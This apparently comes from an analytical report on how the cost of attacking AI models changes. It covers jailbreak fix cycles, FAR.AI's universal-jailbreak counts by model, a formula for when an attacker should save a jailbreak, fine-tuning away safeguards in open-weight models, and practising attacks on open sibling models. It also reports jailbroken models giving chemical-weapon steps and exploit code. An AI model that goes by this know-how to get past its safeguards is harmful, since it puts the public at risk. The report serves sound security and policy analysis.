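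A model's refusal makes an attack harder only if the attacker cannot use another model instead. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on security tasks in AISI's 2026 comparison, and some attacks do not need the best model. In the rebuilding study, the best attempt by the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 97.7% as high as the original protein-design tool.

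## What happens to attack costs on a closed AI service?

A closed AI model runs only on its provider's computers, so a change to the model or its filters can reach every user at once, including attackers. By contrast, Kryptonite had to replace its locks one by one, and each website owner had to install the PHP fixes. On a closed service, a jailbreak can become easy to use once someone publishes it, then difficult again when the provider responds.

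The cycle starts when someone finds a jailbreak and either shares it or reports it to the provider, which may also discover it in its own logs. The provider then trains a filter to recognise the jailbreak, or retrains the model to refuse, so the next attacker has to adapt the method or start again.

### What the provider controls

Anthropic describes four layers of protection around its model Claude Fable 5. Access controls limit who can use the model, and safety training teaches it to refuse. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers during a conversation. Offline monitoring looks for misuse afterwards, so an attacker who gets an answer may still lose their account.

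Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then found a way past its safeguards that made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It trained a new classifier and restored access on 1 July, about three weeks after the release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

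The shutdown resulted from the government's order and is not a normal part of fixing a jailbreak. Still, a manufacturer of locks or smartcards could not have withdrawn every copy of its product on the same day.

A filter that blocks 99% of attempts can protect a closed service better than one would expect from that rate alone. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would need 69 attempts for an even chance of getting at least one through. Someone attacking a smartcard at home can make those attempts unobserved, but the provider of a closed service can see dozens of blocked requests from one account and close that account.

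The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming work. A provider could stop almost every jailbreak by refusing almost every request, but then few people would use the service. The need to keep users therefore limits how far a provider can raise an attacker's costs.

### Why a fix may block the wording but not the method

*Do Anything Now* (2023), an early study of jailbreak prompts from online communities, shows how narrow a fix can be. The researchers tested the prompts on successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and most had stopped working on the November 2023 version. When the researchers replaced the harmful requests in the failed prompts with harmless questions, such as what one plus one equals, the model still refused. It was apparently reacting to the text around the request, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard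 against jailbreaks. Such a safeguard stops people who copy a known prompt but may miss the same idea expressed in new words.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, designed its study *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) around this weakness. The team expected that providers had blocked the exact wording of widely shared prompts, so it collected the techniques behind the prompts and wrote its own versions. The collection has 67 building blocks, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

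They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester on four companies' latest flagship models at the time. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 test requests in any one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices |
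|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, about 1 in 16 random combinations worked, as did 77% of those the expert chose. If the provider had blocked one working combination, an attacker with the same collection could soon have found another. The same collection produced no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on several layers of defence.

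A score of zero means only that cheap attacks failed. The study left out automated attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which cost more but can defeat stronger defences. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) also reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

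### Cheaper to use, but perhaps for less time

Publishing a jailbreak lowers the cost of using it, but may also shorten its remaining life, because the provider can read the same post. These invented figures show how the cost to the next attacker might change:

| Stage | Work for the next attacker |
|---|---|
| Nobody has published the jailbreak | 7 hours to develop one |
| Someone publishes it | 1 minute to copy it |
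| The provider blocks the published wording | 30 minutes to adapt it |
| The provider blocks the underlying method | 7 hours or more to develop another |

On a closed AI service, the cost of an attack can rise and fall repeatedly, so any measurement of it needs a date. The score for a smartcard attack, by contrast, can only fall as knowledge of the method spreads, unless the manufacturer changes the card.

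A fix also limits *N*, the number of uses over which a jailbreak's development effort is spread in the formula *I*/*N* + *E*. If a jailbreak takes seven hours to develop and one minute to use, the average is 43 minutes per use when the provider blocks it after 10 uses. After 1,000 uses, the average is less than a minute and a half. Publication could lower the average by producing a thousand uses in a day, or raise it by prompting a fix after ten.

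Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks scores how easily an attacker can obtain a technique separately from how much effort it takes to use once known. A public technique gets the highest score for ease of access, however much effort it takes to use. Neither score measures how long the technique will keep working, although evaluators may raise the overall rating if no quick fix exists.

A jailbreak can also lose its value even if nobody fixes it. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe if no other tool could find the flaw at the time. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak gets the lowest rating even though the model behaves the same way.

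### How long do public jailbreaks keep working?

To measure a half-life, researchers would have to keep testing the same jailbreaks until half of them had stopped working. The GPT-3.5 study comes fairly close to this. Prompts from the main online communities worked about equally well on the March and June 2023 versions. On the November version, about 71% of them, including those that had previously worked best, succeeded less than 10% of the time.

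The half-life of these prompts would have been just under three months if they had all worked in June and then failed at a steady rate. But some may never have worked well, and the failures look more like the effect of one update than a gradual decline. The estimate also applies to a single model in 2023, so it gives only a rough idea of the scale.

*Do Anything Now* found three prompts from smaller communities that still succeeded more than 80% of the time after the update. OpenAI may have missed them because fewer people had shared them, but the study did not test this explanation.

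*JailbreakRadar* (2024) repeated its tests every two weeks. On GPT-3.5, success rates fell for every method except PAIR, which uses another AI model to write prompts and revise them when they fail. PAIR produces new wording each time, so a filter that looks for known text has little to match. Results on GPT-4 were steadier. Success rates fluctuated even while the version name stayed the same. The researchers suspected small unannounced updates, though some of the fluctuation may have been chance.

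A jailbreak also has to keep working on new models. *JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 methods on eight of OpenAI's GPT models and four of Meta's Llama models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer ones. But some smaller models were harder to jailbreak because they could not follow a complicated jailbreak well enough to give a useful answer. A low success rate can therefore result from a weak model rather than a strong safeguard, and the same jailbreak may work better on a more capable successor.

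Few jailbreaks work reliably across models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 3,212 prompts on twelve models and found that 151 (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on all twelve. The 4.7% is a share of all prompts tested, including any that never worked, so it understates how often a jailbreak that succeeds on one model also works on others.

In a larger comparison, the same study found that reliable jailbreaks carried over more often between models built from the same base model, the network that developers train further. A provider that builds its next model on the same base may therefore keep more of the old weaknesses than one that uses a new base.

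The jailbreaks people choose also change over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to simulate which prompts people would choose each day, and different prompts dominated at different times. But votes only measure popularity, and an old jailbreak may still work after most people stop using it.

### Forty times the effort in six months

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, contains the best-known measurement of attacks becoming harder. It compared two leading AI systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older system and more than seven hours for the newer one, roughly 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, and both obtained answers to requests about biological misuse.

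The two times measure different work. The expert found and applied an already public attack on the first system, but had to develop a new one for the second. In the terms of the smartcard rules, AISI compared a follower on one system with a first attacker on another. The expert had no need to develop a new attack on the first system, which might have taken much longer than 10 minutes.

The 40-fold figure is still useful for an attacker who wants the quickest way in, because a quick public method was enough to break one system but not the other. It does not show that inventing a new jailbreak became 40 times as hard, since much of the increase may come from blocking known attacks, as a fix cycle is meant to do.

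The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the increase as "between model generations". But AISI does not name the systems or say that the same company made both, so part of the increase may come from differences between companies.

The result also covers biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described a model that took AISI's team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The time needed to jailbreak the latest models also varied by provider, from about 30 minutes to five hours. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, including those with the strongest safeguards.

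Davies attributes the improvement more to companies' investment in safeguards than to smarter models. AISI's data from a public attack competition support this, since models' scores on a general science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. A provider therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

All these times are for experts, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer to develop a comparable attack. Its test measured whether the model complied, but not whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. Seven hours is therefore only the time it took to get past the safeguards, and an attacker would still have to do everything that comes afterwards.

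Before Fable 5's release in June 2026, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private organisations tested its safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. This total isn't directly comparable with the figures of 10 minutes and seven hours, because it combines many people's work on a different subject and the search failed. But it suggests that the effort needed to attack at least one well-defended model kept rising, while FAR.AI's results a few weeks later show that it remained low for others.

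### Should an attacker wait?

An attacker with a secret jailbreak can use it now or save it for a more capable model. If they wait, the provider may block it first. A 2026 essay, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, presents a simple model of this choice.

Let *d* be the delay in months and *h* the jailbreak's half-life. The chance that it still works after the delay is:

**2^(−d/h)**

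Let *t* be the time in which AI capabilities double. The essay assumes that a working jailbreak is worth one unit today and gains one more unit with each doubling, so its value after the delay is:

**1 + d/t**

The attacker's expected value is the chance that the jailbreak still works multiplied by what it would then be worth. Waiting pays as long as the value grows by a larger percentage each month than the chance of survival falls. The two rates are equal when 1/(*t* + *d*) = ln 2/*h*, which gives the best delay:

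**d = max(0, h/ln 2 − t)**

The "max" is there because an attacker cannot wait a negative amount of time. For *t*, the essay uses 4.3 months, the doubling time that the research organisation METR found for AI models' task length.

| Half-life | Best delay | Chance it still works | Value if it works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
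| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 8.1 | 3.4 |

If the jailbreak's half-life is less than about three months, the attacker should use it at once. If the half-life is a year, waiting about 13 months nearly doubles the expected value, although the jailbreak will more likely than not have stopped working by then. An attacker who can't risk ending up with nothing would act sooner.

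The essay concludes that current safeguards may look stronger than they are, because attackers could be holding back their best methods. It cites no confirmed case of an attacker saving a jailbreak for later, and relies instead on the example of stockpiled software exploits. The conclusion therefore depends on how realistic the assumptions in the essay's model are.

**The half-life is uncertain.** The rough estimate for public GPT-3.5 prompts, just under three months, is almost exactly at the turning point. Secret jailbreaks should last longer because the provider has no public post to learn from, but outsiders cannot easily measure how much longer. For secret software exploits, the essay cites an estimated median survival of about five years. With that half-life, the formula gives a wait of almost seven years, and a provider would probably replace its models many times in that period.

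The result is less sensitive to the doubling time. Using AISI's estimate of 4.7 months for security tasks shortens the 13-month delay by less than two weeks. However, both doubling times describe growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, and a criminal's income may grow at a different rate.

**A jailbreak's value may not grow linearly.** If it doubled whenever capabilities doubled, an attacker would do best to use the jailbreak at once when *h* is shorter than *t*, but to keep waiting forever when *h* is longer. An attacker who never uses the jailbreak gains nothing, so such growth would have to slow down eventually. If the value instead levels off because a current model can already do what the attacker wants, the attacker gains little by waiting.

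**An attacker may be able to use the jailbreak twice**, although the formula assumes a single use. With a 12-month half-life, waiting 13 months is worth 1.9 units on average. An attacker who uses the jailbreak today gets one unit immediately, so a second use 13 months later needs to add only 0.9 units on average to match that. A working jailbreak would be worth about four units by then, so it would need a 22% chance of still working, compared with the 47% chance it would have if the attacker had not used it. Using the jailbreak carefully today is therefore better than saving it, unless that use would cut its chance of still working by more than half.

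Attackers have more reason to save a good jailbreak for an important target if the provider quickly notices jailbreaks in its logs. If the provider rarely notices them, attackers can use the same jailbreak now and again later.

An attacker may value money now more than money later. The formula leaves out this preference, but Allodi and colleagues' model of software attackers includes it. If income loses 5% of its value to the attacker for each month of delay, the best delay falls from 13 months to about five. Fear that another attacker will use the same jailbreak first would also shorten the delay.

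The model also assumes that defenders strengthen their safeguards after finding new attacks, though according to the essay, some may not. If a provider rarely fixes anything, the half-life is long, but an attacker who uses the jailbreak today also has little risk of losing it.

These objections make long delays less likely but do not rule them out. Waiting is most plausible for a well-funded group that needs one important success on a future model and expects early use to reveal the method. A criminal who wants regular income has more reason to start immediately.

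### When the cost stays low

The cycle raises costs only if the provider acts. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, which makes Grok and is now called SpaceXAI. The report included evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, xAI sent only an automated reply. The company may have fixed the jailbreak anyway, but Barton-Cooper had no way of knowing whether a fix was coming.

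A fix to one model is also less effective when older models can do the same task. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, every model it tested could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Blocking the technique on Fable 5 made that model harder to misuse, but it didn't make the demonstration harder to obtain. Anthropic even passes requests that Fable 5 blocks to Opus 4.8. This matters little here, because Anthropic regards the work as routine and mostly useful to defenders, but it would matter for a more dangerous task.

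A new model does not always fix the weaknesses of the one it replaces. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5, with the same collection of techniques. Of the techniques the expert chose, 10 were universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. An attacker interested in biology would have had to look for a new method, while one planning a cyberattack could have kept using the same collection.

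## What happens to attack costs once model weights are released?

When the provider of a closed service learns of a jailbreak, it can change the one model that everybody uses. A developer that has released a model's weights can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch to it, but an attacker has good reason to keep using the old one.

Zhang (2026) writes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw access, update the filters, monitor use or shut the model down. Anyone with a copy can modify it, run it on their own computers and pass it on. Attack costs for a released model can only stay level or fall, because the developer cannot raise them again with a fix, as it could on a closed service.

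### The five factors for a downloaded model

Releasing a model's weights gives two of the five attack potential factors the easiest rating on the scale. One is the window of opportunity, which becomes unlimited because the attacker has a private copy and can try any number of times without a provider seeing the failures.

Releasing the weights makes knowledge of the target public, because the weights are the complete model. An attacker can change them without understanding what each one does, which researchers still mostly cannot explain. Filters that run alongside the model offer no protection, because anyone running it can leave them out.

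The first attacker still needs some time and expertise to remove the safeguards inside the model. One common way is fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on new examples. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) says that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo the usual safeguards with negligible compute. ENISA lists a high-end graphics card as standard equipment.

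The example below uses the smartcard points, but the levels are invented. The first attacker removes the safeguards from a model small enough to fit on one graphics card, and the follower downloads the modified model.

| Factor | First attacker | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a week: 2 | Under an hour: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
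| Access | One copy: 0 | One copy: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 1 | Standard: 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **2** |

The sum is 10, well inside the "no rating" band, which ends at 15. Even a much stronger safeguard would raise the rating only to "enhanced-basic". If removing it took experts in several fields more than four months and several kinds of bespoke equipment, the top level for all three factors, identification would score 20 points. The follower's download would still score two, for a total of 22.

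ENISA wrote these rules for smartcards, so the 22 is not an official limit for model weights. But the calculation shows that two factors score zero for every attacker, and that the follower skips nearly all the work that the others measure.

### When the attack becomes a file

Removing a safeguard changes some of the model's weights. Whoever does this can upload the modified model, and others can then use it without repeating the removal or understanding how it works.

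On a closed service, a provider's fix limits *N* in the formula *I*/*N* + *E*, but nothing limits it once the weights are released. If the removal costs $100 and 1,000 people download the result, the development cost is 10 cents per person. The file also has no half-life in the sense used for jailbreaks, because nobody can change the copy on the attacker's disk. A hosting site can delete its own copy, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

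Modified models appear quickly and in large numbers. Within days of OpenAI releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, people had posted altered versions that no longer refused requests on public hosting sites. The same year, the researcher Bahrad Sokhansanj analysed 8,608 online repositories of models with weakened safeguards. In a test of 20 of them, the modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with about 19% for unmodified models. More than half of the repositories used a format suited to home computers.

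People often upload the same modified model in several sizes and formats, so the 8,608 repositories represent fewer separate attacks. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use, because one person may download a file repeatedly, and many users want a model that answers harmless questions without refusing. Still, Sokhansanj found that the top 5% of uploaders accounted for more than 60% of downloads, which fits the pattern of a few people modifying models for many others to use.

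A modified model resembles a smartcard master key, for which exploitation earns no points because the script already contains the key. In both cases, the first attacker passes on a finished result. A stolen master key gives access to other people's cards, and the operator can respond by replacing those cards or changing the key. No operator can do this for a modified model, because the attacker wants the model's help and the downloaded copy already provides it.

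Released model weights are more like a device with a flaw the manufacturer cannot repair. In 2019, a researcher published a flaw in the start-up code of iPhones from the 4S to the X. That code is in permanent memory, so Apple could not correct it in phones it had already sold. Apple's newer phones did not have the flaw, and the number of vulnerable phones has fallen as old ones break or go out of use. Model files do not wear out, and anyone can copy them, but they lose value over time as newer models become more capable and defenders prepare for what the old ones can do.

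### Making the safeguards harder to remove

Developers can try to make the attack harder for the first attacker by using *tamper-resistant* safeguards, which are hard to remove even for someone who has the weights.

Most safeguards hold up poorly once model weights are released because developers add them at the end of training. A model that has learned to refuse a dangerous question may still contain the answer, and a little fine-tuning brings it out. Some methods try to erase the knowledge after training, but Maiwald and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning quickly restored the knowledge.

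Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge as well as change the model's behaviour. In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that filtering data this way can resist harmful fine-tuning more than 10 times as well as defences added after training.

That figure comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a joint project with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The team trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data that excluded material related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of that material. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* adds that, before this fine-tuning, the models scored close to random guessing on tests of the dangerous knowledge but kept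 their general abilities.

This is the strongest evidence that a safeguard can survive release, but an attack of 10,000 steps is still inexpensive. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that one such run takes close to 10 hours on a single high-end processor and costs about $50. At the same price per step, 300 steps would cost $1.50, so filtering makes the attack over 30 times as expensive in this comparison.

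*Deep Ignorance* presents 10,000 steps as an attack that the models withstood, while Maiwald and colleagues treat it as roughly what is needed to recover the knowledge. If the models had not fully recovered the knowledge by then, $50 is only the price of the largest attack tried, and full recovery would cost more.

Filtering has another limit. *Deep Ignorance* itself reports that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or lets the model search for it.

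### The October 2026 test on protein models

Pretraining data filtering is especially common in biological models, which developers usually release with open weights. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some developers have cited filtering to justify releasing the weights. AISI therefore tested how well filtering works and found it "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

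In the study, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the training data. They compared the models on viral and other proteins, using tasks such as predicting how a mutation affects what a protein does.

Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models made only 36% of the normal improvement in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% for other proteins. The 36% figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of 13% to 60%. In the largest model, most of the loss came from one family of viruses, so the average overstates the protection for many other families.

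The team then trained the filtered models further on the missing data until they matched the unfiltered ones. The table shows the cost of this training for the broadest filter, based on one measure, the ability to fill in hidden parts of viral proteins. An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations. The study gives the dollar cost only for the largest model, and the other dollar figures assume the same price per calculation.

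| Parameters | Computing needed to recover | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $13–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

For the largest model, this is less than half a percent of the compute used to train it originally. By a common rule of thumb, that training took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, which would cost roughly $19,000 at the same price. Someone who has the filtered weights can therefore avoid nearly all of that cost and pay only for the missing part of the training.

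The cost rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If the cost grew in proportion to size, a model 100 times as large would cost $5,000 to $8,000 to restore, which would stop some individuals but few organisations. These figures are a guess far outside the range of sizes tested, and there may be cheaper methods than fine-tuning.

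The study also has limits in the other direction. It measures how well a model handles viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. It covers one type of model, with one training run for each version. It also leaves out the cost of finding and preparing the missing data, which is small for proteins because most of the data are public, but could be the largest expense for other subjects.

Protecting data may therefore hinder attackers more than protecting the weights. The filtered models did not generalize from other proteins to the missing viral families, so an attacker without the data would have had much less to work with. Maiwald and colleagues consider this encouraging for data access controls, and Righetti and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the cost of producing the data.

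The two studies do not fully contradict each other. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering holds up better than safeguards added later, a comparison that Maiwald and colleagues cite but did not repeat on protein models. In both studies, an attack at the scale tested cost under $100. Filtering therefore looks strong compared with other safeguards but weak given how little it costs to undo, and that cost matters more to a follower. Tamper resistance raises *I*, the first attacker's cost, but does not affect *E* once someone has uploaded a restored model. To protect a released model, a safeguard has to stop even the most capable person willing to share the result.

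A developer might reduce the risk from released weights by steering dangerous knowledge into a small part of the network during training and cutting that part out before release. This leaves two models, a complete one for trusted users on a closed service and a reduced one for everybody. Maiwald and colleagues mention having both models as an advantage over filtering, but they did not test whether the reduced one resists fine-tuning any better.

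### Running the model and using its answers

A modified model is free to download but may be expensive to run. Amazon's open model Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 550 gigabytes and needs at least seven graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Buying these would cost far more than the €10,000 that ENISA allows for standard equipment. Renting all seven would cost $28 an hour, based on the $4 an hour per processor that Maiwald and colleagues assume.

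Many companies also run open models for paying customers, so a user may not need any hardware. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models a routine laboratory question through such a service. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. DeepSeek's open model answered for five cents and Kimi K3 for 99 cents, and an expert graded both answers at 85%. Both models that answered were unmodified, so no safeguards had been removed. One harmless question is weak evidence of how the same models respond to dangerous ones, but the test shows how little access can cost.

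A company that hosts a released model can keep logs, apply its own filters and close accounts, which restores some of the control lost when the weights were released. But an attacker can switch to another host or run the model on rented servers, and the model's developer can't prevent either.

Hard tasks cost more than single questions. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested the open model GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Removing every safeguard would not have reduced that cost, because the money pays for the model's work on the problem.

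The attacker also has to act on the output. Zhang divides an attacker's resources into six kinds: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A capable model can supply part of the first two. It does not provide a laboratory, a way to move stolen money or people to carry out a plan. The need for these limits an attacker only partly, because better advice may reduce how much of them the attacker wastes.

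### How far behind are open models?

Since release is permanent, the remaining protection against the most dangerous abilities is that open models do not have them yet. How long this lasts depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

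The lag was 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so any single figure depends on the measurement date. The figure also leaves out models that companies have not released, so the lag behind the best existing model is probably longer.

The gap in cybersecurity was wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, compares models' scores on a set of security tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported the 6-7 month gap in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a September estimate based on the length of the tasks a model can complete.

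| Subject | Lag | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | About 3 months | December 2026 | Raschka |
| General ability, US open models only | About 6 months | December 2026 | Raschka |
| Length of tasks | About 4.4 months | September 2026 | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | 4–7 months | July 2026 | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Barry |

AISI estimated a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its measure the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed. Barry's later figure does not show that it widened again, because the two organisations use different tests. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi's weights from November, a gap of about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while openly available models have become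 more capable.

The gap between open and closed models can be much smaller in a particular subject than it is on average. Zhang cites OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss, in which the larger version scored 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models on practical biology questions.

The lag between closed and open models limits what a closed model's safeguards can achieve. However long it takes to jailbreak the closed model, an attacker who can wait a few months may be able to download an open model of similar ability instead. The safeguards therefore give defenders time, which they can use to fix software or tighten checks on dangerous materials. They protect for longer only if open models stop catching up or the attacker needs the best model currently available.

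### Open models as practice targets

An open model can also help an attacker against a closed one. The smartcard rules describe a similar situation, in which an attacker can practise on a *sibling product* before attacking the real target. A sibling product is already on the market and shares useful features with the target, but has fewer active protections or more functions.

When a laboratory uses special test samples to speed up its work, they add up to nine points to the identification score, on the assumption that an outsider would struggle to get them. If a sibling on public sale would work just as well, ENISA reduces those points to two, or to zero once that fact is common knowledge. For example, if the rest of an attack scores 22 and the samples add nine, the total is 31, which is "high". With a public sibling, the total falls to 24 or 22, both of which are "enhanced-basic".

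In AI, the clearest example of a related system on which to practice an attack is a released model that companies use as the basis for private products. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, developed jailbreaks on several released models and tried them on versions further trained for other tasks. The jailbreaks worked significantly better on models derived from the one used for practice than on unrelated models. In this test, the attacker could not query the target while preparing.

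An attacker who can practise on a related model with released weights regains part of the unlimited access that a closed service prevents. The attacker makes the failed attempts on their own copy, and the provider's logs show only the final attempts, so a provider that relies on noticing repeated failures has fewer to detect.

Attackers have no copy of the largest closed models to practise on. Anthropic, for example, has not released the weights of any Claude model. Attackers can practise on an open model instead, but jailbreaks seldom work reliably across unrelated models. An open model also lacks the separate filters and account checks around a closed service. Practising on it may help an attacker get past the closed model's refusal training, but the attacker still has to discover how those filters and checks work on the live system.

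How useful a released model is to someone attacking a chatbot built on it depends on what the chatbot's company has disclosed. An evaluator following ENISA's rule would give no points for finding the model if the company names it in its documentation, but could give two if the company keeps the name secret.

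## When does publishing a method do more good than harm?

Publishing a method can also prompt defenders to act. Website owners rushed to install the PHP fixes because they had heard about the flaws, and Kryptonite offered new locks because so many people had seen the videos. The debate over whether that benefit justifies the help to thieves predates computers. In 1851, the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs picked two of the most respected locks in Britain in front of witnesses. An 1853 treatise based on his work answered complaints about such demonstrations by arguing that thieves already knew far more about picking locks than a book could teach them.

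### The case for publication

Security researchers still argue that attackers may already know the method, and they have some evidence. Attackers were using the flaws that Bilge and Dumitras studied before disclosure, often for months. For AI, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. But a method that a few attackers know may still be out of reach for thousands of others, and in the Bilge and Dumitras data, attacks multiplied only after disclosure. The argument works when most people who would use the attack already have it, or could find it with little more effort than copying it would take.

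Defenders may also need the details. A network administrator can use demonstration code to recognise an attack, and an outside expert can check whether a fix blocks the whole method or only one version of it. The usual reply is that the developer can learn all this privately, while everyone else only needs to know which update to install. Publication therefore helps most when many people have to act and a simple update isn't enough. In *Securing AI*, written before ChatGPT appeared, the Georgetown University research centre CSET expected such cases to be common in machine learning, where fixes often remove only part of a vulnerability and make the system perform worse. It therefore wanted disclosures to tell users how to protect themselves.

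Publicity can also force a developer to act. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) found that, at any given moment, a software company that had not yet fixed a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix if the flaw was public. However, the data are from the early 2000s, and pressure helps only if the company is able to fix the flaw. If it can't, its customers suffer the attacks without getting a fix.

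The last argument for publishing is that secrecy eventually fails. The MIFARE cipher stayed secret for 14 years, which is long enough for defenders to do a lot, but NXP mostly used the time to sell more cards. AI probably makes such long delays rarer, since the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio found that agents can already rebuild some research tools from an abstract. Even so, the fact that a secret will come out is a reason to prepare, and it is a reason to publish now only if nobody would use the extra time.

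### When a secret protects something

In 2004, the law professor Peter Swire tried to explain why two groups of experts held opposite beliefs. Computer scientists said there was no security through obscurity, while soldiers said that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he argued that each group was right about its own usual circumstances. He asked how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases:

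| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: publishing does little harm |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: tell selected defenders | Military: keep it secret |

Swire also explained that how well hiding a defence works depends on how effective the hidden defence is against a first attack, how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each one, whether they tell each other, and whether the defender can change the defence before the next attempt. For example, a pit covered with leaves may catch the first intruder, but it will not catch the tenth if earlier intruders have told the others about it and nobody has moved it.

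Secrecy is a poor defense for software sold to millions of people, because attackers can try again and again on their own copies and share what they learn. A closed AI service also faces a huge number of attempts from attackers who constantly talk to each other, but the provider can change its filters overnight, so a secret about them only has to last until the next change. A weakness in released weights will still be there when the secret comes out, because the copies people already have stay the same.

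The model doesn't include numbers for any of this, so two people can accept all of it and still disagree about whether publishing a particular flaw would do more good than harm. They may have different estimates of how much attackers would learn.

### How long should the developer have?

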